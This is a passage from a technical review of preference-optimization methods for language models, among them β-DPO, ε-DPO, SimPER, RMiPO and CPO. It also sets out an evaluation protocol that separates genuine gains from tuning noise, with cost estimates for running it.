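If tuning can matter more than the choice of loss, it makes sense to look for methods that need less of it. Some methods adjust a sensitive setting during training, some remove it, and some change the loss so that mistakes do less damage. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how sensitive DPO can be to β. Of the values tested on Mistral 7B, only β = 0.01 did fairly well on MT-Bench, and some others left the model below its SFT starting point.

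### Adjusting β for each batch

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *β-DPO* that the best β depends on the data. With Pythia 1.4B and Anthropic's dialogue pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. When they widened the quality gap within each pair by replacing the rejected responses with text from a small SFT model, raising β helped instead.

Their method starts from a base value β₀, usually 0.1, and computes M = β₀m for each pair. It then sets one β for the whole batch:

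$$\beta_{\mathrm{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0, \qquad M_0 \leftarrow 0.9\,M_0 + 0.1\,\bar M$$

Here $\bar M$ is the batch average, M₀ is a running average over batches, and α is a scaling factor. β rises when the model separates the current pairs unusually well. A filter also samples 80% of each batch, favouring pairs whose M is close to M₀. The selection probabilities follow a normal density whose width σ is a running average of the spread in M.

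For the earlier pair with m = 13, M = 1.3. In this example, α = 0.6, σ = 0.8, the running average was 0.5 and the batch average is 0.9.

1. The running average becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54.
2. The pair's selection weight is exp(−(1.3 − 0.54)²/(2 × 0.8²)) = 0.64, relative to a pair exactly at M₀, so it will probably stay. A pair with M = 3.5 has a weight of 0.001 and will nearly always drop out.
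3. If the remaining pairs still average 0.9, β becomes (1 + 0.6 × 0.36) × 0.1 = 0.122.
4. The pair's loss falls from 0.241 to 0.187. Its gradient weight barely changes, from 0.0214 to 0.0208, while that of a pair with m = −5 rises from 0.062 to 0.079.

The higher β shifts the batch towards pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. But M₀ is a running average that follows the batch average, so β stays close to β₀. At α = 0.6, correcting a β₀ that is ten times too low would require a batch average 15 above M₀, so someone still has to choose a reasonable β₀.

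On the dialogue data, β-DPO raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for Pythia 410M, from 42.8% to 48.7% for the 1.4B model, and from 51.5% to 57.1% for the 2.8B model. To test sensitivity, Wu, Xie and colleagues tried nine values of α from 0.2 to 2.0 and filtered out between 10% and 50% of the pairs. They report that an adaptive β beat a fixed one throughout, and that α between 0.6 and 1.0 usually worked best.

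The paper calls the method insensitive to the filter ratio, but its appendix recommends tuning the ratio, because the best share to remove was 30% for the largest model and 50% for the smallest. The learning rate stayed at its default of 5×10⁻⁷, and the tables don't report variation between seeds. Using a running average for M₀ does spare users from choosing its value. With M₀ fixed at six values from 0 to 10, the 2.8B model's win rate ranged from 53.2% to 56.8%, compared with 57.1% for the running average.

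Outside its original setting the method can fail badly, as its lopsided loss to DPO in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* showed.

### Adjusting β for each pair

Wu, Xie and colleagues also applied their formula to individual pairs. On data where 40% of pairs had a wide quality gap, this gave a win rate of 16.8%, below plain DPO's 29.2% and the batch version's 34.9%. They attribute the low win rate to outliers. The formula can also make β negative, which at α = 0.6 happens for any pair whose M is more than 1.67 below M₀. Unless the code prevents this, training then pushes that pair in the wrong direction.

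Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, use a different rule, called ε-DPO. It estimates how the model's preference on a pair would change if β were slightly lower or higher:

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\epsilon}, \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\epsilon}$$

This takes no extra training. At the DPO optimum, a response's log-ratio to the reference model is its reward divided by β, plus a constant for the prompt. Dividing β by 1 + ε therefore stretches the differences between log-ratios by the same factor. ε-DPO applies this token by token, which is an approximation, using the scores f (logits) from which each model computes its next-token probabilities:

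$$f_{\beta^-} = (1+\epsilon)f_\theta - \epsilon f_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad f_{\beta^+} = (1-\epsilon)f_\theta + \epsilon f_{\mathrm{ref}}$$

Let z be the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's. The rule for each pair is

$$\tilde\beta = \begin{cases}\beta^- & \text{if } z(\beta^-) > z(\beta) > z(\beta^+)\\ \beta^+ & \text{if } z(\beta^-) < z(\beta) < z(\beta^+)\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

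The average of these values becomes β for the next batch.

For small ε, one can expand the logarithms to see what the rule measures:

$$z(\beta^-) - z(\beta) \approx \epsilon\,(m - K_c + K_r)$$

$K_c$ and $K_r$ are the KL divergences between the two models' next-token distributions, summed along the chosen and rejected responses. If m = 13, $K_c$ = 6 and $K_r$ = 4, the term in brackets is 11, so this pair's β falls. Pairs with large margins therefore tend to get a lower β, the opposite of what β-DPO does. Lee, Han and colleagues found the same contrast in models they trained with DPO.

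At ε = 0.01, one adjustment changes β by only about 1%, but the changes accumulate. Suppose that in every batch 60% of pairs get the lower value and 40% the higher one. Over 469 updates, β falls from 0.01 to 0.0063 at ε = 0.005, to 0.0041 at ε = 0.01 and to 0.0018 at ε = 0.02. So part of ε's effect is to set how fast β changes during training, which fits the finding that KL divergence grew faster with a larger ε.

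ε-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from DPO's 40.3% to 46.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 26.8% to 35.6% for Mistral 7B. On Arena-Hard, the Mistral model scored 17.2%, below SimPO's 21.0%. Lee, Han and colleagues searched four learning rates and three values of ε for each model, and started β at 0.01, the best value for DPO in Meng and colleagues' search. The selected learning rate was 3×10⁻⁷ for Mistral and 7×10⁻⁷ for Llama, so this setting still needed tuning.

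In a comparison on Gemma 2 2B that tried four values of β from 0.01 to 0.5, with ε and the learning rate fixed, ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO. That result concerns the best achievable trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, so it doesn't establish that ε-DPO's score depends less on β.

Lee, Han and colleagues criticise β-DPO for treating a large margin as a sign of a pair's quality. In their example, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith, and the chosen response is little more than links while the rejected one is an attempt at a biography. The trained model nevertheless gives the chosen response a margin of 88. They argue that a higher β would strengthen the gradient from this probably mislabelled pair. But a pair's weight, βσ(−βm), increases with β only while βm is below about 1.28. This pair is far past that point, so it contributes almost nothing to the gradient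 whether or not β is raised. The example still supports their broader claim that margins are an unreliable guide to quality.

### Removing β, or adapting the target margin

SimPER, from Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, has no adjustable setting in its loss and no reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -p_c + p_r, \qquad p = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

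Here p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. In the running example, the average log-probabilities are −1.15 and −1.475, so $p_c$ = 0.317, $p_r$ = 0.229 and the loss is −0.088.

SimPER's gradient multiplies the update to each response's average log-probability by the exponential of that average. If the rejected response's average falls to −3, this factor drops to about 0.05 and training barely lowers the average further. DPO and SimPO use the same factor for both responses, so they can keep lowering the probability of a response that is already very unlikely. Xiao and colleagues found that the chosen responses lost less probability under SimPER than under SimPO.

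They also argue that SimPER approximately minimises the total variation distance between the model and the distribution of chosen responses, but their proof leaves out the length normalisation. Without it, the chosen response in the example has a probability of e⁻¹¹⁵, and the bound on the distance is almost 1, the largest value the distance can take. The argument therefore explains little about training on long responses.

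The experimental case for SimPER is better. Xiao and colleagues used the same loss on five models. On the four with 7 or 8 billion parameters, SimPER's length-controlled win rate was 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's. However, the learning rate, batch size and training length still have to be set, and the loss implicitly fixes two more values at 1: the power to which each p is raised and the weight of the second term. Tuning such an implicit value can improve results, as it did with the β added to ORPO and ASFT.

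The newer method by Liao and colleagues, RMiPO, keeps SimPO's loss but computes the target margin γ for each pair. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is how much the prompt raises a response's log-probability:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y\mid x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}, \qquad \gamma = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\Delta)}$$

Δ is the chosen response's PMI minus the rejected one's. PMI is used to discount stock phrases that are likely after any prompt. With the published bounds of 0.3 and 1.6, γ is 1.6 when Δ is zero or negative, 1.09 at Δ = 0.5 and 0.31 at Δ = 5. PMI is a sum over the whole response, so differences of several units are probably common in long answers. If so, γ is usually at or near one of its two bounds for those answers.

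RMiPO uses β = 2 and the same two bounds for all four models. Its length-controlled win rates are within 0.6 points of SimPER's, a difference well within the noise from AlpacaEval 2's prompts. Liao and colleagues adapt only γ because, they argue, β just rescales the gradient and can't change where training settles. But β also appears inside the sigmoid, where it changes the relative weights of the pairs. They acknowledge that β must be in a reasonable range, and that RMiPO avoids tuning for each task but doesn't reduce the number of hyperparameters.

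### Adding a supervised term

Another way to limit damage is to keep rewarding the chosen response directly. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) does this by adding an SFT term to a preference loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \beta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$$

The same value of the new weight λ can have quite different effects in two codebases if one sums the SFT term over tokens and the other averages it. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −115 and −118, and β = 0.1. The preference term then weights the chosen response's gradient by 0.043. At λ = 1, a summed SFT term has a weight of 1, about 23 times as large. Averaged over 100 tokens, the SFT term has a weight of 0.01, about a quarter of the preference term's.

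Xiao and colleagues found that CPO and a version of SLiC with an SFT term beat DPO on GSM8K in all four 7B and 8B setups, but had lower length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, CPO scored 67.4% on GSM8K and 28.9% on AlpacaEval 2, while DPO scored 49.8% and 40.3%. This suggests that the SFT term protects existing abilities but somewhat lowers chat scores. Chen and colleagues found that methods without an SFT term were especially sensitive to the learning rate, which is another reason to add one. However, Xiao and colleagues' benchmark results come from selected configurations and don't test sensitivity.

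### Robustness to wrong labels

Some losses are designed for datasets in which a share q of labels is wrong. Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − q:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}} = -(1-q)\log\sigma(\beta m) - q\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The loss has its minimum at βm = log((1 − q)/q). For q = 0.1 and β = 0.1, this gives a target margin of about 22, so the loss limits the margin much as IPO does.

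A second approach corrects the loss so that random label errors cancel on average. Write ℓ(m) for the DPO loss and use

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{corr}} = \frac{(1-q)\,\ell(m) - q\,\ell(-m)}{1-2q}$$

A correct label contributes this expression, and a flipped label contributes the same expression with m replaced by −m. Averaging the two with probabilities 1 − q and q cancels the ℓ(−m) terms and leaves ℓ(m).

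The table gives the strength with which each loss raises the margin at q = 0.1, leaving out the common factor β.

| βm | DPO | Conservative loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 1.3 | 0.214 | 0.114 | 0.339 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 |

The gradient of the corrected loss always favors a larger margin. As the margin grows, the gradient's magnitude with respect to the margin levels off at q/(1 − 2q), which is 0.125 when q = 0.1, instead of falling to zero. The loss is correct on average for any fixed model, but nothing in it limits the margin during a long run or at a high learning rate. It could therefore tolerate wrong labels better than DPO and still be more sensitive to training length. Both losses also require a value for q, which practitioners rarely know.

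β-DPO's results on mixed data concern yet another kind of robustness. As the share of wide-gap pairs rose from 10% to 40%, DPO's win rate fell by 21.0 points and β-DPO's by 22.8. β-DPO scored higher at every mixture, but its score was no more stable. It did hold up better when responses were sampled at a higher temperature, which makes them more random. At temperature 1, β-DPO won 54% of comparisons and DPO only 25%. That is useful to people who deploy the model, but it says little about how carefully they must tune training.

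### Whether tuning disappears or moves elsewhere

Liao and colleagues list the hyperparameter values to search for each method. The number of combinations, excluding the learning rate, roughly measures how much tuning each method still needs. The table includes AlphaDPO, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues use a coefficient α in addition to SimPO's β and γ.

| Method | Settings fixed in advance | Settings searched | Combinations |
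|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | β | 3 |
| SimPO | None | β, γ | 24 |
| AlphaDPO | None | β, γ, α | 24 |
| β-DPO | β₀ = 0.1 | α, filter ratio | 24 |
| ε-DPO | Initial β = 0.01 | ε | 3 |
| RMiPO | β = 2, γ from 0.3 to 1.6 | None | 1 |
| SimPER | None | None | 1 |

By this count, β-DPO replaces a search over three values with one over 24 combinations. ε-DPO replaces one search with another of the same size. RMiPO needs no search, but its bounds for γ are the ends of the range listed for SimPO, so it benefits from tuning that others have done.

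SimPER and RMiPO provide the strongest evidence for these methods. Each used one fixed loss on several models and matched or beat SimPO's reported length-controlled win rates. This is valuable to someone who can do only one training run, especially since the best DPO settings can differ greatly between datasets.

However, the new methods were probably compared with one old set of baseline runs, so the comparisons are less independent than they look. Xiao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline thoroughly, but for the two instruction-tuned models, all 36 of their baseline scores on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench equal those that Lee, Han and colleagues took directly from the SimPO paper. Liao and colleagues also describe extensive tuning, but their table contains the same 36 scores, along with SimPER's published results. The four main models also come from only two families, are similar in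 size and were trained mostly on UltraFeedback prompts, and the main results do not include variation between seeds.

If a method's performance changes little as one hyperparameter varies, that doesn't show the method is robust to all of them. Even plain DPO can look robust to β when the learning rate is low. Removing β may also make the learning rate more important, because β normally determines when a preference pair stops contributing much to the gradient.

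To tell whether a method removes tuning or moves it elsewhere, one can compare its scores at three levels of tuning. These numbers are invented:

| Method | Published settings | Learning rate tuned | Everything tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50 | 53 | 58 |
| Method P, without β | 56 | 58 | 58 |
| Method Q, without β | 50 | 58 | 58 |

All three methods reach 58, so their best scores don't show which needs less tuning. Full tuning gains 8 points for DPO and Q, but only 2 for P. P removes most of the need for tuning, while Q shifts it to the learning rate. Making this comparison for a real method requires a joint search over the learning rate, training length and any new settings, on models and data that weren't used to choose the published values. The main results for β-DPO, ε-DPO, SimPER and RMiPO don't include such a search. They make it plausible that some users can skip tuning β or γ,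 but don't show how carefully those users must then tune the learning rate.

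## Evaluation practices that separate generalisation from tuning noise

A researcher testing whether one method beats another, or needs less tuning, has to control how each method is tuned and which prompts and judges are used to tune it. The protocol below does this for a comparison of eight methods.

### Six steps and the errors they rule out

Before the first run, the researcher writes down each method's search space, the number of configurations, the score used for selection and the treatment of diverged runs. This prevents the researcher from giving the new method extra trials until it beats the baseline. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), which reports how language models failed a preregistered test of their reliability as measuring instruments, provides a useful checklist for this stage. Under the checklist, researchers measure the noise in repeated readings before freezing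 the design, and may not change the metric or move a threshold afterwards. In a preference study, they can measure that noise by having the judge score the same saved responses twice.

The second step is to choose configurations on one set of prompts and compute the final score on another, with a different judge. Separate prompts rule out a configuration that only suits the selection prompts, and a separate judge rules out one that exploits the first judge's errors. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* used 500 prompts for tuning, 400 for comparing variants and 800 for confirmation, but scored all three sets with the same reward model, so these scores couldn't show whether a model had learned to exploit it. The paper's AlpacaEval test is a better check for this because it used a different judge. The selected 8-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% on that test, compared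 with 16.4% for DPO.

If a method's best hyperparameter value lies at the end of its search range, the researcher extends the range. For example, if the best of four learning rates is the lowest, 3×10⁻⁷, the next run uses 1.5×10⁻⁷. Otherwise a method can look weak only because it was badly tuned. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins*, the chosen values for β-DPO and two other DPO variants, MMPO and γ-PO, were all at the end of their ranges. SimPO had only two values per setting, so its best value had to be at an end. The paper's table of searches has no entry for DPO itself. To keep budgets equal, every method should be allowed the same number of extra runs for extending its range.

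Next, the researcher retrains each winner with several new seeds and excludes the search score from the final average. This removes the advantage of a lucky training run. Comparing the final losses or weights shows whether the new seeds changed the run. This check would have exposed the sampler fault that Li found.

The fifth step is to compare the retrained models on the same prompts and correct for the number of comparisons. Eight methods form 28 pairs, but only seven involve DPO. Seven independent tests at the 5% level have a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing 5% by the number of tests keeps that chance to at most 5%, but it increases the smallest gap the study can reliably detect by about 26% with seven tests and 41% with 28. Naming the comparisons of interest in advance therefore helps.

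Finally, the report gives the distribution of scores over all configurations, including failed runs, alongside the retrained winner's score. The best score alone can hide that a method works in only two of 24 configurations. With the full set of scores, readers can also estimate the expected best score for their own tuning budget.

### Checklists and shared protocols

Several recent guidelines written for other kinds of study cover parts of this protocol. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to report model versions and configurations, include an open model as a baseline and check model outputs against human judgement. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), also for software engineering, requires confidence intervals for all main results and warns that a seed sent to a commercial service may not make its output reproducible. This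 matters for preference studies that use a commercial judge, because the provider could update the judge between the evaluations of the baseline and the new method.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) defines a successful replication as one that falls within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original mean. That margin is stricter when the original study used fewer seeds. If the scores are normally distributed and the mean and standard deviation come from three runs, a new run of exactly the same method falls outside the margin about 23% of the time. With ten original runs, this happens about 9% of the time.

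Li released OXRL, a shared protocol for preference training that includes common code for 51 algorithms, fixed configurations, a prescribed evaluation with statistical tests, and the raw outputs. Someone with a new method only has to supply its loss function. The common code removes differences between codebases, but the comparison of 20 DPO variants used default settings. To follow the steps above, the protocol would also need a search space for every method, a count of all the configurations tried, and a separate set of prompts for selection.

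### Comparison at equal KL divergence

Two tuned models may differ in quality because one method is better or because one model moved further from the reference model. To separate these explanations, a researcher trains models with each method at several values of β, saves several checkpoints from each run, and measures every checkpoint's score and KL divergence from the reference model on the same prompts. The researcher then plots score against KL divergence for each method and compares the curves at equal KL divergence.

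Suppose DPO scores 57% at a KL divergence of 10, 61% at 20 and 58% at 40. If a paper compares DPO's final checkpoint, at 40, with a new method that stopped at 20 and scored 61%, the new method looks 3 points better. The two methods tie at a KL divergence of 20, so the apparent gain came from training DPO for too long.

Response length complicates the comparison because KL divergence adds up over tokens. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiments, SimPO had a lower KL divergence than DPO but also wrote shorter responses. When average KL divergence is divided by average length, SimPO drifted about 3% further than DPO per token, while LN-DPO drifted 12% less. A comparison at equal total KL divergence would therefore have allowed SimPO more change per token than DPO. Reporting both total and per-token divergence makes this difference visible.

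Two models with the same KL divergence from the reference model can have changed in different ways. For example, one may give more accurate answers while the other adds headings. Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning and found that equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. If two methods score equally at one KL divergence, that doesn't settle which to use, because one may keep improving at larger divergences while the other declines.

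Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted Pareto fronts, which keep only the runs that no other run beats on both score and KL divergence. Pairwise methods reached higher scores, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Fronts also have selection noise, because a method with more runs has more chances of a lucky point. Methods based on log-odds don't start near zero KL divergence when β is high, so the curves of two methods may share only part of their KL range.

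### New prompts: a study of domain shift

Testing on fresh prompts from the same source can show that a configuration scored well by chance, but not whether what the model learned carries over to other kinds of prompt. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras tested this in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), using the base models Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They compared SFT alone with DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO on three tasks, each with a source domain that had preference data and a target domain for testing.

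| Task | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts | CNN and Daily Mail articles |
| Helpful answers | An engineering forum | A cooking forum |
| Safety | Requests about cybercrime | Requests about violence and physical harm |

For the first two tasks, GPT-5 nano compared each response with a reference from the dataset. The safety score was the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag. The generalisation gap is the source score minus the target score.

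These are the summarisation win rates for Llama 3.1 8B when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the improvement on news over the SFT model.

| Method | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 22.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 22.7 |
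| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 23.6 |

Gains over a common starting model are easier to interpret than the gap between a model's scores on the source and target domains. In the comparison by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model already scored 29 points differently on Reddit (the source) and news (the target) before any training, so the gap partly reflects how hard the references in each domain are to beat. They conclude that offline methods specialise too much in the source domain and that GRPO prevents this. But DPO scored within two points of GRPO and PPO on news, and its gap is large because it gained 30 points on Reddit, where GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15.

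The comparison also used one fixed configuration per method, and the paper reports no repeated seeds. DPO's learning rate was 1×10⁻⁵, ten times GRPO's. All runs used LoRA with rank 16 and scaling factor 16, which by the earlier estimate moves the weights one to four times as far as full fine-tuning at the same learning rate. When Meng and colleagues tuned DPO, they tried no learning rate above 1×10⁻⁶. The strong specialisation on Reddit may therefore come from the learning rate as much as from the loss.

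The result also did not hold on the second model, OLMo 3 7B. With the same preference-training settings, DPO's gap was −1.0 points and GRPO's was 8.3 points.

The other tasks behaved differently. Most gaps for helpful answers were small. In the safety task, learning to refuse requests about cybercrime helped little with violence. Llama's score on violence was 32.9% before training and only 39.5% after GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime data.

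### Pseudo-labels and the cost in diversity

Karouzos and colleagues also tried to adapt the models to the target domain without human preference labels. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote up to three responses to each target prompt. Each became the chosen response in a pair, with the dataset's own response as the rejected one.

Pseudo-labelling prompts from the target domain worked better than any change of method. On news, it raised DPO's win rate from 58.1% to 78.5%, and a tenth of the new data gave almost the same result, 77.1%. Pseudo-labelling Reddit prompts raised the win rate only to 62.9%, so most of the gain came from training on news prompts. In safety, GRPO's target score rose from 39.5% to 95.6%. One exception was OLMo, where SFT on the larger model's responses had brought the target safety score to 95.6%, but DPO on the pseudo-labelled pairs then lowered it to 63.1%.

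However, the news win rates probably overstate the improvement. The training pairs favour the larger model's text over the dataset's references, and the judge later scores the trained model against references of the same kind. In a check on 200 pairs, this judge preferred the larger model's summaries to the references 96.5% of the time, so a model can score well just by imitating the larger model.

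The gain came with a loss of variety. To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 articles. Semantic diversity is one minus the average similarity between numerical representations of the summaries' meanings, so a score near zero means that the summaries have almost the same meaning.

| Method, Llama 3.1 8B | News win rate with pseudo-labels | Diversity, Reddit data only | Diversity with pseudo-labels |
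|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 83.4 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| KTO | 83.0 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| ORPO | 82.4 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| GRPO | 80.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| DPO | 78.5 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

PPO's diversity barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.22, but it was already the lowest of any method trained on Reddit data alone. Some similarity is desirable, since 16 summaries of one article should report the same facts. But the summaries were also repetitive across articles. About 10% of the pseudo-labelled models' summaries followed one template, beginning with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human references. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect this, so diversity has to be measured separately.

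### Other judges, human raters and unrelated skills

Changing the judge's instructions can alter a comparison even when the responses stay the same. On the cooking questions, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a prompt that told the judge to penalise engineering jargon. The win rate of DPO trained on the engineering forum fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while that of DPO with pseudo-labels rose from 75.5% to 79.0%, widening the gap from 14 to 21 points. The two prompts measure somewhat different things, so neither result is simply the correct one, but a conclusion that holds under both is safer.

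Human raters can reveal errors that several judge models share. In the same study, three people per domain rated 60 pairs of responses. Individual raters agreed with the judge on 62% to 80% of the pairs that weren't ties. The raters agreed with one another on 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs, so the judge agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other. But with 60 items, an agreement rate of 70% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A sample of this size can expose a very poor judge, but detecting a bias of a few points towards one method requires many more labels, on responses from both methods.

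Testing unrelated skills can show whether training has damaged them. After training 1.5-billion-parameter models on grade-school mathematics, Li tested them on science questions and two sets of common-sense problems. All six training methods gave average scores between 59.0% and 59.5%, compared with 59.3% before training, so the training did no visible harm to these skills. However, the models only had to choose between given answers, so these tests can miss damage to longer generated text, such as repetition.

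### Frozen settings on a second model family

Retuning every method on a second model family shows whether the ranking of methods holds, while running the original configurations unchanged shows whether the published settings carry over to it.

Suppose a new method scores 60 on the first model and DPO scores 58. On the second model, with settings frozen from the first, the new method scores 52 and DPO scores 55. Retuning raises these scores to 59 and 57. The new method is better on the second model only after retuning, so a paper that reports only the retuned scores would leave out the result that matters to someone who can't run a new hyperparameter search.

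When Gorbatovski and colleagues repeated their pipeline on Mistral 7B, pairwise losses kept their advantage, but IPO replaced ORPO as the best method on AlpacaEval 2. This is further evidence that small differences among the pairwise methods aren't stable.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* comes closer to a test of frozen settings, although both its models belong to the Llama family. It tuned its baselines at 1 billion parameters and lists one set of loss coefficients for both sizes. On the 800 confirmation prompts, the SPO-basic baseline's win rate against DPO rose from 43.3% at 1 billion parameters to 54.2% at 8 billion, while β-DPO's fell from 24.5% to 8.7%. Some of the change may be noise because each size had only one seed, but β-DPO's fall is far too large to come from the choice of prompts.

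### What the protocol costs

Testing eight methods in 24 configurations each, with three seeds per configuration, takes 576 runs. The table is based on an assumed 10 GPU-hours for each run and its evaluation, and on Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Design for eight methods | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 configurations, three seeds each | 576 | 5,760 | $17,280 |
| 24 configurations with one seed, then ten new seeds for each winner | 272 | 2,720 | $8,160 |
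| 24 configurations with one seed, then three new seeds for each winner | 216 | 2,160 | $6,480 |
| Four learning rates, then five more values of β, then three new seeds | 96 | 960 | $2,880 |
| Published defaults, three seeds | 24 | 240 | $720 |

Searching with one seed makes it harder to identify the best configuration. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a configuration that is truly 1 point worse than another beats it 24% of the time with one seed each and 11% with three. This is usually a small loss, because the mistakes mostly involve configurations that are almost equally good. Running each winner with ten new seeds then reduces the standard error due to seeds in the gap between two methods to 0.45 points, compared with 0.82 in the 576-run design. The winners in the 576-run design would still need new seeds, because the original ones helped to select them.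 The 272-run design therefore gives a better comparison of the winners with less than half as many runs.

The 96-run design never tests most combinations of learning rate and β, so it can miss the best one and can't show the distribution of results over the whole grid. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) used this kind of search for models from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, choosing a learning rate at β = 0.1 and then tuning the settings specific to each method. It also avoided having to generate responses by selecting configurations on pair accuracy. This shortcut is riskier, because Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that pair accuracy had little relation to win rate for DPO.

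Another option is to stop weak runs early. If the researcher drops the worse half of the configurations after a quarter of each run, 24 configurations use as much compute as 15 full runs. But this favours runs that improve quickly. It would keep the small-β runs that peaked after a quarter of an epoch, and might drop slower runs that would eventually do better.

### Objections to the protocol

The most common objection to such tests is their cost to academic groups, which varies widely. Li's study of about 240 runs took 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705, while the experiments of Ahrabian and colleagues took 86,000 GPU-hours, or about $258,000 at the same price. Under the assumptions in the table, a group with $3,000 can't compare eight methods properly. It could compare two, with 24 configurations each and ten new seeds for each method's best configuration, in 68 runs costing $2,040. This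 would answer a narrower question than comparing eight methods at default settings, but more reliably.

Groups can also save money by using small models, but the results may not hold for larger ones, so Li advises testing at the intended size. Li bases this advice on a ranking reversal that has other possible causes, but Gorbatovski and colleagues also found a gap between pairwise and pointwise losses at 8 billion parameters that barely showed at 3 billion. Small models are still useful for finding bugs, estimating seed noise and ruling out settings that diverge. The final comparison has to use models of the intended size and include at least a short search over learning rates.

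Held-out benchmarks also become less reliable as more groups use them, even if every group follows the rules. Suppose 20 groups develop equally good methods and each tests its method once on AlpacaEval 2. Under the earlier assumptions about shared prompts, the highest score will be about 2 points too high on average. If later groups build on the winning method, their work will also be partly fitted to chance features of the benchmark.

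New evaluation prompts prevent overfitting to the old ones for a while, but old and new scores aren't comparable, so someone has to rerun the baselines. A hidden test set with one submission per method lasts longer, but an organisation has to maintain it and pay for the judging. Public validation data runs out quickly. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* took 1,200 evaluation prompts from a HelpSteer3 validation split with 1,920 usable comparisons. Anyone who improves on its method after studying those results will need new prompts.
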